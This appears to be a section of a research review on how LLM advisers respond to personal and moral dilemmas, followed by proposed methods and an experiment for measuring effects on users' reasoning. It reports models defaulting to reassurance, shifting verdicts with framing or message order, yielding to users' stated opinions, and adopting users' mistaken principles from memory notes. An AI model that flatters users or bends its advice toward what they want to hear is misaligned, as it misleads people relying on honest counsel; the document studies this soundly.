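Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, compared GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro with human advisers on 1,280 situations from Reddit. They rated how comforting or challenging each reply was, and whether it encouraged a realistic view and left the person able to choose. These ratings gave five styles of advice. A "Healer" constructively comforts the person, while a "Stoic" constructively challenges them. An "Enabler" offers comfort that bypasses the person's own judgement or accepts unsupported claims, a "Doomer"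 is harsh and offers no way forward, and a "Technician" gives neutral, practical help.

The models replied as Healers 91.3 to 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 46.2 per cent for people. The researchers measured how varied the replies were with an effective number of manners, N = exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of replies in each manner. N is 1 for an adviser that always uses the same manner and 5 for one that uses all five equally. It was between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models and 3.87 for people. GPT-5.4-nano rated the replies, and using other judge models changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

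More variety is not necessarily better. A Healer, by definition, supports the person's own choice and a realistic view, so a Healer's reply need not be sycophantic. When Kumar and colleagues trained a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, to imitate human replies, its replies became about as varied in style as people's, but much of its new criticism was merely harsh. Where the human adviser had challenged someone constructively, 57 to 68 per cent of the imitations were Doomers. A group of 178 people experienced in giving advice ranked the imitations above the original model's replies only about a quarter of the time, even when judging which reply would help more in the long run.

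The original model rarely challenged people constructively. Given six attempts at each situation, it produced a constructive challenge in only 7.9 per cent of situations where the human reply had been challenging, but it produced support in 97.2 per cent of those where support was the target. If the wedding guest wants to stay silent mainly because she dreads the conversation, an adviser like this will probably comfort her, whereas a good friend would ask about the dread.

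Preference training seems to be only one source of this style. Olmo's developers have published versions of the model from successive training stages. The share of Healer replies rose from 26.9 per cent before the model learned to act as an assistant to 70.2 per cent after it learned from example replies, and to 78.2 per cent after preference training. Most of the increase therefore came before preference training, so changing how raters compare replies might not be enough to reverse it.

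### Verdicts that depend on how users tell the story

A model's verdict can change even when its style of advice stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 conflicts from Reddit, asking who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is within the 4 to 13 per cent that changed when the models were asked the same question again. Retelling the conflict from another point of view, such as the third person, altered 24.3 per cent. The wedding guest might therefore get a different answer by writing about "a woman whose friend is getting married".

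The format of the question mattered even more. Across three formats, one of which gave the model the story without any instructions, the verdict was the same in only 35.7 per cent of cases. Some of this disagreement may come from the measurement. Replies to the story alone often contained no clear verdict, so another model had to assign them to one of five categories, and two human raters agreed on the category only 66 per cent of the time. But even between the formats that explicitly required a verdict, it was the same in only 67.6 per cent of cases.

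Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, found similar problems in newer models. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and they tested two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, alongside Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-pro. They ran 48,000 scripted conversations about 200 dilemmas. In each conversation, a simulated user gave one reason for an action and one against it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). It may have favoured its own replies, though on a sample its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86 per cent of the time.

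All four models ignored remarks about the weather, and they generally adjusted their advice appropriately when the user added a relevant fact. But when two reasons came in separate messages, the models favoured whichever came second. Swapping the order reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Putting both reasons in one message reversed it in 10 to 24 per cent.

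Some of these reversals may be random, because the researchers did not repeat the conversations with several random seeds. A model might also have some reason to attend to the later message. If the guest first mentions her friend's right to know and then adds, "but it would ruin her wedding", the second remark may show what troubles her most. That would justify discussing it more fully, but not changing the recommendation just because she mentioned it last.

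### Do models yield to the user's opinion?

In some of these conversations, the user also said what they thought they should do. The final advice from GPT-5.4-pro and the two Gemini models then shifted towards the user's view by an average of 2 to 6.5 per cent of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6's advice did not shift significantly. The average shifts were small, but the shift in a single case could reach 75 per cent of the scale.

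The models' reasons also changed to include more language justifying the user's preferred option, especially in the reply immediately after the user stated it. Tennant and colleagues call this "moral deliberative sycophancy". It is harder to notice than praise because, as with the persuasive chatbot in Hong Kong, the user cannot tell from a single conversation which reasons the model left out.

Models can also lean towards negative judgements. Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, had three versions of GPT-5.4 rate morally ambiguous scenarios after a user had stated a rating. The models moved most consistently towards negative ratings, while strongly positive ones had little effect or the opposite effect. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, narrators who added that they had done nothing wrong often got a harsher verdict. A model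 may therefore agree more readily with a guest who calls herself a terrible friend than with one who insists she is blameless. By contrast, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found high rates of endorsement in 11 models in 2025, but their main test used open requests for advice, not ratings or verdicts.

A good adviser should also accept helpful corrections and resist bad ones. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested this with nine models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. After a model answered a two-choice question, they asked again and added that experts or most people favoured the other answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2 per cent of their wrong answers and abandoned 31.8 per cent of their right ones. On moral questions, the figures were almost equal, at 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models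 cannot distinguish good pressure from bad on moral questions.

The data do not support this conclusion well, because before any pressure the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3 per cent of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, the answers marked right and wrong are in effect two random groups, and pressure should change both equally often. The labels or the two-choice format may be at fault for the low score, since the benchmark consists largely of fairly clear cases. The study provides better evidence of how much models differ in yielding to pressure. Under misleading pressure, GPT-4o abandoned 13.1 per cent of the moral answers that matched the benchmark, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2 per cent.

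### What stored memory adds

An assistant with memory keeps notes on a user and consults them in later conversations. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three memory tools that developers can add to a model. For each of 200 moral questions on which people largely agree, they generated an earlier conversation in which the user defended a principle that favoured the wrong answer. The model then answered the question using either the whole conversation or the tool's notes.

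The researchers measured sycophancy as the share of questions that the model answered correctly without any history but got wrong, in the user's favour, with it:

| What GPT-5.2 had in front of it | Sycophancy on moral questions |
|---|---|
| The whole earlier conversation | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6 per cent with the whole conversation to 40.2 per cent with Mem0's notes.

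This likely happens because the notes keep the user's claim but omit the objections to it. Suppose the wedding guest said last month that friends should never interfere in a couple's affairs, and the adviser gave her several reasons to doubt this. A tool might store only "User believes friends should not interfere". The next time she asks for advice, the model's input would present her belief as settled, without the reasons to doubt it.

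Other results support this explanation. With Mem0, sycophancy was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view in the earlier conversation (43.7 per cent) or criticised it (42.1 per cent). It fell to 6.9 per cent when the user had accepted the criticism, presumably because the notes then recorded the change of mind. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy by including the assistant's side of the conversation or summarising the whole exchange. Notes also helped when the user's stored belief was correct, leading models to fix 72 to 87 per cent of the moral answers that had been wrong.

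The study did not cover the memory features built into ChatGPT or Claude. Errors would also be harder to define on contested questions, since a user may reasonably want advice that takes account of their principles. But the guest's principle could still mislead the adviser if she had only been trying it out.

### Why one label does not fit

A single conversation can include all of these behaviours. Suppose the guest asks what to do, and the model replies that only she can judge, then advises her to confront the fiancé this week. She says she would rather stay out of it, and the model agrees, in the same warm tone, that silence could be the kindest choice. When she changes her mind and asks for a message to the fiancé, the model writes it in full.

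Read alone, the first sentence suggests that this adviser withholds judgement. The advice to confront the fiancé is directive, and the reversal looks sycophantic. All three descriptions can be true because the first concerns how certain the model sounds, the second whether it recommends something, and the third how it reacts to disagreement. Training may well encourage all three, since a hedge makes a reply seem careful, a recommendation makes it seem useful, and agreement pleases the user.

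The steady tone could also mislead the guest. Most people sound different when they change their advice, or explain why they changed it. A model that sounds equally warm and fluent whichever option it recommends gives her little sign that its advice has changed, especially if she asks in separate conversations.

### What developers aim for and what researchers have measured

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its Model Spec (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode" and wants ChatGPT to be less sycophantic* reports that OpenAI updated the document in early 2025 to reduce flattery, wanting models to act like "a firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". On sensitive topics, OpenAI wanted them to search for the truth with the user, and to take clear stances on some issues, such as disinformation.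 OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also stressed users' freedom to explore and debate ideas.

OpenAI presents these as aims. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" that the company keeps adjusting its systems towards, and they introduce tests of how closely models follow it. These tests can measure whether a model follows OpenAI's rules, but not whether following them helps users think.

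The outside measurements suggest that OpenAI has only partly achieved its aim. GPT-5.4-pro, released after the 2025 update, still moved slightly towards users' moral views. GPT-5.1 was one of the three models that replied almost entirely in the reassuring manner. Reassuring users is different from praising them, but it doesn't sound much like being a firm sounding board.

The clearest statement of aims from Anthropic in this research comes from Sharma and colleagues, who argue that an assistant should help people discover their own values instead of substituting its own. This is the researchers' position and not necessarily a company rule. They also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred replies that risked displacing the user's judgement, so training with good aims does not guarantee good conduct.

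Anthropic's models also did well in one study and badly in another. In the 48,000 conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model not significantly swayed by users' opinions. In the other study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted users' mistaken principles about 40 per cent of the time when it had Mem0's notes. The two studies used different models and kinds of question, so they cannot show which company's assistants are less sycophantic overall.

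These figures can't be assumed to hold for newer models without fresh tests. The most recent models whose advice these studies rated were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the figure of 63 replies out of 72 comes from models already in use in March 2025. The experiment with 520 participants used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but it measured what people asked the models, not how the models advised them.

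## How should the effects of advice style be measured?

Researchers should record a user's stance, confidence and reasons separately, before and after the conversation, and then test how the user handles a new question without the adviser. Stance change is the easiest of these to measure, but two advisers can have opposite effects on users and still produce the same average change. Users can often score well on measures of reflection just by repeating what the adviser said.

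### Equal change, opposite effects

Suppose four people rate telling the friend about the affair on a scale from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right). They then talk to adviser A and rate the act again. Now suppose the same four people had talked to adviser B instead.

| | Ratings | Mean change | Mean absolute change | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 3, 5, 6 | | | 2.5 |
| After adviser A | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
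| After adviser B | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 0 | 1 | 6.5 |

The mean change is zero for both advisers because, with each one, two people moved up by a point and two moved down by a point. The mean absolute change, which ignores direction, is 1 for both. But adviser A brought the group's views closer together, while adviser B pushed them further apart. This difference shows up in the variance, which is the average squared distance from the group's mean of 4.

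Different advice styles could well produce these two patterns. A flattering adviser strengthens each person's existing view, which pushes ratings towards the ends of the scale. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues tested had instructions to raise low ratings and lower high ones, which pulls ratings towards the middle. A researcher who compared these two advisers only by average change might conclude that they had the same effect.

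Measuring variance also helps distinguish convergence from regression to the mean. Random fluctuation pulls extreme ratings towards the middle, but it also pushes other ratings away from it, so the spread of the whole group should stay about the same. A clear fall in variance across a large, unselected group is therefore better evidence of convergence than a fall in ratings among people who started high.

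Signed and absolute change can differ a lot in real data. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, the published figures imply that altruistic advice raised ratings by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Individual ratings changed by an average of 14.8 points in either direction, so roughly a fifth of the total change went against the advice. Some people whose ratings moved against the advice may have been resisting the adviser, and others may have put the slider in a slightly different place.

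None of these figures shows which adviser's users thought better. Adviser A may have persuaded everyone to take a middle position, while adviser B may have helped each person find the consideration that mattered most to them.

### How much of the advice did the user take?

Researchers who study advice often use a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

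A user who starts at 3, hears a recommendation of 7 and ends at 5 has moved 2 of the 4 points, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the user did not move, and 1 means they fully adopted the advice. A negative weight means they moved away from it, as *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) explains.

The formula separates influence from prior agreement. As *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, a person's final answer may be close to the advice because they changed their answer a lot or because their first answer was already close. The formula gives a high weight only in the first case.

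The formula fails for two of the three main styles in this report. If the user starts at 7 and a sycophantic adviser also says 7, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If an uncertainty-preserving adviser recommends nothing, there is no number to put in the formula. Saying that there are good reasons on both sides is not the same as recommending the midpoint, 4. If researchers entered 4 anyway, a user who moved from 3 to 4 would appear to have followed a recommendation that the adviser never made.

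The ratio is also unstable when the advice is close to the user's first answer. Suppose one user starts at 6, hears a 7 and drops to 4, while another starts at 1, hears a 7 and rises to 3. The first moved 2 points away from the advice and the second moved 2 points toward it, but their weights are −2 and 0.33, and the average of −0.83 suggests that people strongly resisted the advice.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses two remedies. The first drops cases with a small gap (under five units on that study's scale) and limits the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. The second estimates a single weight for everyone, which gives cases with a larger gap more influence. The estimate is Σmg / Σg², where m is how far a user moved and g is the gap between the advice and their first answer. For the two users above, this is (−2 × 1 + 2 × 6) / (1² + 6²), or about 0.27. The study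 also limits this estimate to between 0 and 1. Doing so would be a mistake in research on moral advice, because it would hide any backlash, such as the move towards altruism after the argument about fortune-telling squirrels.

An average weight of 0.2 is also ambiguous, because everyone may have moved a fifth of the way toward the advice, or one person in five may have adopted it completely while the rest ignored it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* therefore also reports the share of people who changed their answer at all.

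### An example: does a warm tone make advice more persuasive?

*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, used weight of advice to test the effect of "parasocial cues", ways of speaking that create a feeling of closeness. The 108 participants rated their judgments on four dilemmas from 0 to 100, discussed each dilemma with a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then rated their judgment again. In one dilemma, about a friend's wedding and a suspected affair, 0 meant staying silent and 100 meant telling everything.

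Every version of the chatbot recommended a number and argued for it. The control version wrote impersonally, the warm version spoke to participants in a caring way, and the third used "we", as if it and the participant were working through the problem together.

The recommendation depended on the participant's own first answer. In the wedding dilemma, it was about 20 points lower than that answer, so most participants had a similar distance to move. This mostly avoids the problem of small gaps, but a high weight does not necessarily mean that a participant changed sides. Someone who started at 90 heard a case for leaning more towards silence and a recommendation of about 70. Even with a weight of 1, this person would still favour telling, though less strongly.

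The recommendations also had to stay on the scale. In another dilemma, an accountant finds that her boss is misreporting expenses. The chatbot favoured reporting him more strongly than the participant did, unless the participant had already answered 100, in which case it also recommended 100. The weight is undefined when the recommendation equals the participant's own answer, which happened in 47 of the 432 judgements, 33 of them in the accountant dilemma. Leaving these out probably makes the advice look more influential, because these participants could only keep their answer or move away from the advice.

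The average weight was 0.26 for the warm chatbot, 0.19 for the control and 0.14 for the one that said "we". These differences were not significant (p = 0.254). Most individual weights were close to 0, with a much smaller cluster around 1, so few participants had a weight near the overall average of about 0.20.

The result is weak evidence about the effects of warmth, because participants did not rate the warm chatbot as warmer than the control (4.04 versus 4.37 out of 7). The third chatbot said "we" far more often than the others, but participants felt no more strongly that it shared their situation. Oleksa acknowledges that the study therefore tested the effect of giving a chatbot certain instructions.

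Participants talked more to the warm chatbot. They typically sent three messages per dilemma instead of one, and wrote 4,490 words in total, compared with 1,751 in a control group of the same size. But the number of messages was unrelated to the weight of advice, so conversation length would have been a misleading measure of influence. The word counts are also not evidence that these participants reflected more, because Oleksa did not code their messages for reasons.

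Among participants with lower initial confidence, the warm chatbot had more influence than the control (0.28 against 0.11, p = 0.031). This is weak evidence because Oleksa made about 16 such comparisons. If they were independent and no effect existed, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 56 per cent. "Lower" confidence meant below 8.25 out of 10, so many of these participants were still fairly confident.

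A pilot study with 12 people, in which the chatbot never changed its position, may be more useful to designers. Participants moved away from its advice in about 27 per cent of cases. One explained, "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too." Oleksa then allowed the chatbot to concede up to 5 points when a participant raised a new consideration. An adviser's style includes how it responds to objections, so a study that describes only its opening message omits an important part of that style.

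### Asking users how they thought

The simplest way to measure reflection is to ask users about it. Ryu and colleagues adapted a questionnaire that does this, but its scores partly depend on what the adviser did, and agreement with any of its ten statements, such as "I considered new possibilities", counts as open-minded. People who tend to agree with survey statements will therefore get high scores, as will people who want to seem thoughtful. Adding statements such as "I had stopped listening by the end" would reduce the effect of the tendency to agree, but not of the wish to seem thoughtful.

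People may also not know what affected them. In Landes and colleagues' third study, the three kinds of advice had clearly different effects, but the groups agreed to about the same extent that they would have given the same answer whatever the AI had recommended (p = 0.938).

A questionnaire can also measure familiarity with a topic. In *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026), 45 science and engineering students discussed a memory-recording smart lens with each other and with three AI participants. Before and after the discussion, they rated statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Most people would feel more inclined to agree with that statement after an hour of discussing consequences. It would be more informative to describe a different technology and ask the students to name its consequences.

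### Counting reasons and alternatives

Researchers can ask users to write down every consideration and option they can think of after receiving advice. This requires a good record of what they thought beforehand. In *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), participants wrote about a personal decision without help until they had nothing to add, and then talked to the assistant. Researchers can use such a record to sort the reasons a user gives afterwards into those the user already had, those the adviser introduced and new ones the user thought of.

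Reasons that came from the adviser are the hardest to interpret. If the adviser says that a friend has a right to know and the user later writes "she has a right to know", the user may have understood the reason or may only be repeating it. Software can detect copied phrases, but not ideas that the user has copied and reworded. A better check is to ask the user why the reason matters in this case and what would make it matter less. A user who has understood it might answer that it would matter less if the friend had once said she would rather not be told.

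Some advisers avoid giving opinions. The agent in *Why This and Not That?* (2026), for example, told participants who asked for advice that it could not give any. This makes it easier to attribute the reasons a user gives to the user rather than the adviser. The attribution is still only partial, because a question such as "How would her parents feel?" also introduces a consideration.

A user's reasoning can improve while their list of reasons gets shorter. For example, a wedding guest might begin with nine reasons, realise that six are excuses for avoiding an awkward conversation, and finish with three. Counting reasons alone would make this look like a decline. Raters should therefore also judge whether each reason is relevant and fits the facts, and whether the user has compared it with the reasons on the other side.

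### Integrative complexity

Integrative complexity is a measure of how people structure their reasoning. Raters look for differentiation, which means recognising more than one side of an issue, and integration, which means connecting the sides. They usually score a passage from 1 to 7. These made-up answers show the main steps:

| Approximate score | What the wedding guest writes |
|---|---|
| 1 | "It's none of my business, so I'll stay out of it." |
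| 3 | "Telling her would let her choose, but it might ruin the wedding." |
| 5 | "A happy wedding is worth protecting only if she would still want it knowing the truth, so I should first find out what she'd want." |

The measure has the advantage of not depending on which option the guest prefers, but it also doesn't depend on whether her reasoning is good. In the hit-and-run dilemma, "He didn't do it, so I have to tell the police" would score 1. An elaborate argument that weighed friendship against the small chance of a conviction could score 5 while excusing a serious injustice. People can also pick up phrases such as "on the other hand" from an adviser that uses them a lot.

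Automated scoring adds further errors. Conway, Conway and Houck evaluated a program that scores integrative complexity and support its use, but they warn that such tools are dangerous if nobody fully checks them. *Enhancing Theory-Informed Dictionary Approaches with Glass-box Machine Learning* reports that methods based on word lists perform relatively poorly, particularly when they simply add up a score for each word. Such a method could give a high score to someone who repeats "however" without making a second point.

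### Stating the other side's case

A user who has considered both options should be able to make a good case for the one they reject. Economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of this ability, the ideological Turing test, in 2011, according to EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test*. People write an argument for a view they oppose, and judges try to tell it apart from arguments by people who hold the view. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, developed it into a measure of open-mindedness that does not depend on self-reports.

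The ideological Turing test is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but people may pass it without much understanding. *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* found that supporters of each American party could convincingly imitate the other in 100-word statements. They may understand each other better than they think, or familiar political language may be easy to imitate at that length. A moral dilemma has fewer slogans to borrow, but users may be able to repeat a whole opposing argument that the adviser has just given them. People can also state an argument well without giving it any weight in their own judgment, as debaters do.

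Taking the Ideological Turing Test may itself change people's attitudes. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, used it as a way to reduce hostility, by having some of their 203 participants defend the opposite side. Researchers who use it as a measure should therefore give it only after users have rated their final stance and confidence.

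### Long replies, polite replies and the people who rate them

Reply length is the weakest measure of engagement. People write more when an adviser asks more questions, when they feel they should thank it, or when it has misunderstood them and they have to explain again. Length is still worth recording as a check on the other measures. *Automated scoring of question complexity* compares its trained models with a word count, and any automated score for reflection should have to outperform one too. A score that doesn't is probably just measuring length.

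Politeness can have a similar effect. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses a language model to apply the Discourse Quality Index, which gives credit for justifying claims and for treating others with respect. The index is meant for group discussion, where respect matters. In a private conversation about a dilemma, a courteous user who considers nothing new should not score higher than a blunt one who reframes the question. Researchers can avoid this by scoring courtesy separately.

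Human raters can judge meaning, but they are slow and may disagree. Seo and colleagues asked students to rate each other and the AI participants on contribution, diversity of perspective and influence on their thinking. A participant could get a high influence rating by raising a good point or simply by being persuasive.

Language models can rate thousands of conversations, but they may give higher ratings to fluent text that resembles their own, which is what a user who copies the adviser will write. Researchers should compare the model's ratings with those of trained people, as *Using LLMs to Identify Indicators of Persistence from Students' Dialogues* does with several versions of ChatGPT and expert coders. They should make this comparison separately for each advice style, because a model's ratings might match people's well overall but be too high for users who echoed one adviser.

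Both kinds of rater should see the user's reasons without knowing which adviser the user spoke to. Researchers can test the raters by including decoys, such as a long, polite summary of the adviser's own points and a short, rude message with one new and important reason. Raters who score the summary higher are not measuring reflection.

### Why higher confidence is neither good nor bad

For factual questions, researchers can check whether people's confidence is justified. If someone is 70 per cent sure of each of a hundred answers, about seventy should be right. A contested moral dilemma has no agreed correct answer, so researchers can't calculate whether someone who is 90 per cent sure of their view is too confident.

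Ryu and colleagues describe their results as a "confidence-competence trade-off" because confidence rose most with the advisers that left participants rating themselves as less open-minded. But they say they did not assess whether decisions were correct, and their questionnaire does not measure competence in any other sense. Confidence may be justified when it comes from answering an adviser's objections.

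A fall in confidence is just as ambiguous. The guest may have noticed something important, or the adviser may have worn her down by repeatedly asking "Have you considered the other side?"

Researchers should measure whether users' confidence responds to reasons. After the conversation, they could give the guest a relevant new fact, for instance that her friend once said she would never want to hear about an affair. If the guest favoured telling her, this should normally make the guest less sure. Another group would learn something irrelevant, such as a change of florist, which should not affect their confidence. After talking to a good adviser, users would respond only to the relevant fact, whether the conversation had made them more or less confident. Asking users separately how sure they are of their answer and whether they have thought about it enough would also help.

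Some dilemmas have clearer answers. If a person becomes surer that an innocent worker should go to prison, researchers can say that the person has become more confident in a mistaken view.

### A study that could separate these effects

The main experiment would randomly assign both an adviser's style and its verdict. For the wedding question, that would give eight kinds of adviser:

| | Favours telling | Favours silence | No verdict |
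|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for its verdict | "She needs to know. Tell her." | "It isn't your news. Say nothing." | |
| Praises the user | "You're so loyal. Tell her." | "You're so tactful. Say nothing." | "With your judgement, any choice is fine." |
| Helps the user examine the question | "I lean towards telling. What speaks against it?" | "I lean towards silence. What speaks against it?" | "What would each choice cost her?" |

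A sycophantic adviser's verdict depends on what the user wants to hear, so the effect of its praise is hard to separate from the effect of its agreement. If researchers assign the verdict at random, the praising adviser will agree with some users and contradict others. Researchers can then see whether praise has an effect on its own or only when it comes with agreement.

Two more groups would have no adviser. One would answer the questions twice with an unrelated task in between, to show how much answers change by themselves. The other would write about the dilemma alone for as long as the other participants spend with an adviser. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* includes a similar group, which follows written instructions for reflection, alongside an AI group and a group that does not reflect. Without the writing group, researchers might credit an adviser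 with benefits that come from thinking about the question for ten minutes.

The advisers should be equally warm and write about the same amount. Ryu and colleagues told their flattering adviser to be a "sincere and warm friend" but told the neutral one to give "cold analysis", so warmth could account for some of the differences they found. Landes and colleagues handled length well by adding neutral facts to the advice that gave no reasons. The Leiden thesis shows that instructions are not enough, so researchers should test beforehand whether people notice the intended differences and no others. They should also require a minimum number of messages but let people continue, because a fixed length would hide who had lost interest.

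Before the conversation, participants would rate their stance and confidence, write down the reasons on both sides, and suggest any third option. Afterwards they would repeat these tasks without seeing the transcript. Writing reasons first might make people think more carefully or commit them to a view, so a randomly chosen half should skip the first round. Comparing the two halves' final answers would show whether the first round had made a difference.

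A week later, participants would get two new dilemmas and no adviser, so they couldn't score well just by repeating what the adviser had said about weddings. In one, a cousin is about to buy a house and the participant knows that the seller has hidden serious damp. In the other, the participant has heard an unconfirmed rumour about a colleague's husband. Someone who had learned to weigh whether to tell should notice that the evidence is much weaker in the second case, while someone who had only learned "always tell" would speak up in both.

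The combination of results would be more informative than any one of them:

| What happens | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Stance moves towards the random verdict, and the user can't explain why | Moral deference |
| Confidence rises, but the reasons stay the same | Reassurance |
| The user gives better reasons straight afterwards, but not for the new dilemmas | Borrowed arguments |
| Stance stays the same, but the user reasons better about both old and new dilemmas | Reflection |

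Such a study would have to be large. Researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups. Detecting a modest difference of 0.3 therefore requires about 180 people per group, or 1,800 for all ten groups. The Leiden thesis had 34 to 37 people per group, so it could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.7 or more.

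The final part would follow up on what people actually do, using a separate group of participants who face real decisions. These decisions should be fairly minor, such as whether to tell a flatmate that her cooking smells, because it would be wrong to give a deliberately flattering or one-sided adviser to someone deciding whether to leave a violent partner. A month later, researchers would ask participants what they did, whether it matched what they had decided, and whether they would do it again. Researchers should not assume that speaking up is the better outcome. With everyone's permission, they could also ask the flatmate how the conversation went. People who regret what they did may be less willing to reply, so researchers should check whether dropout rates differ between users of different advisers.
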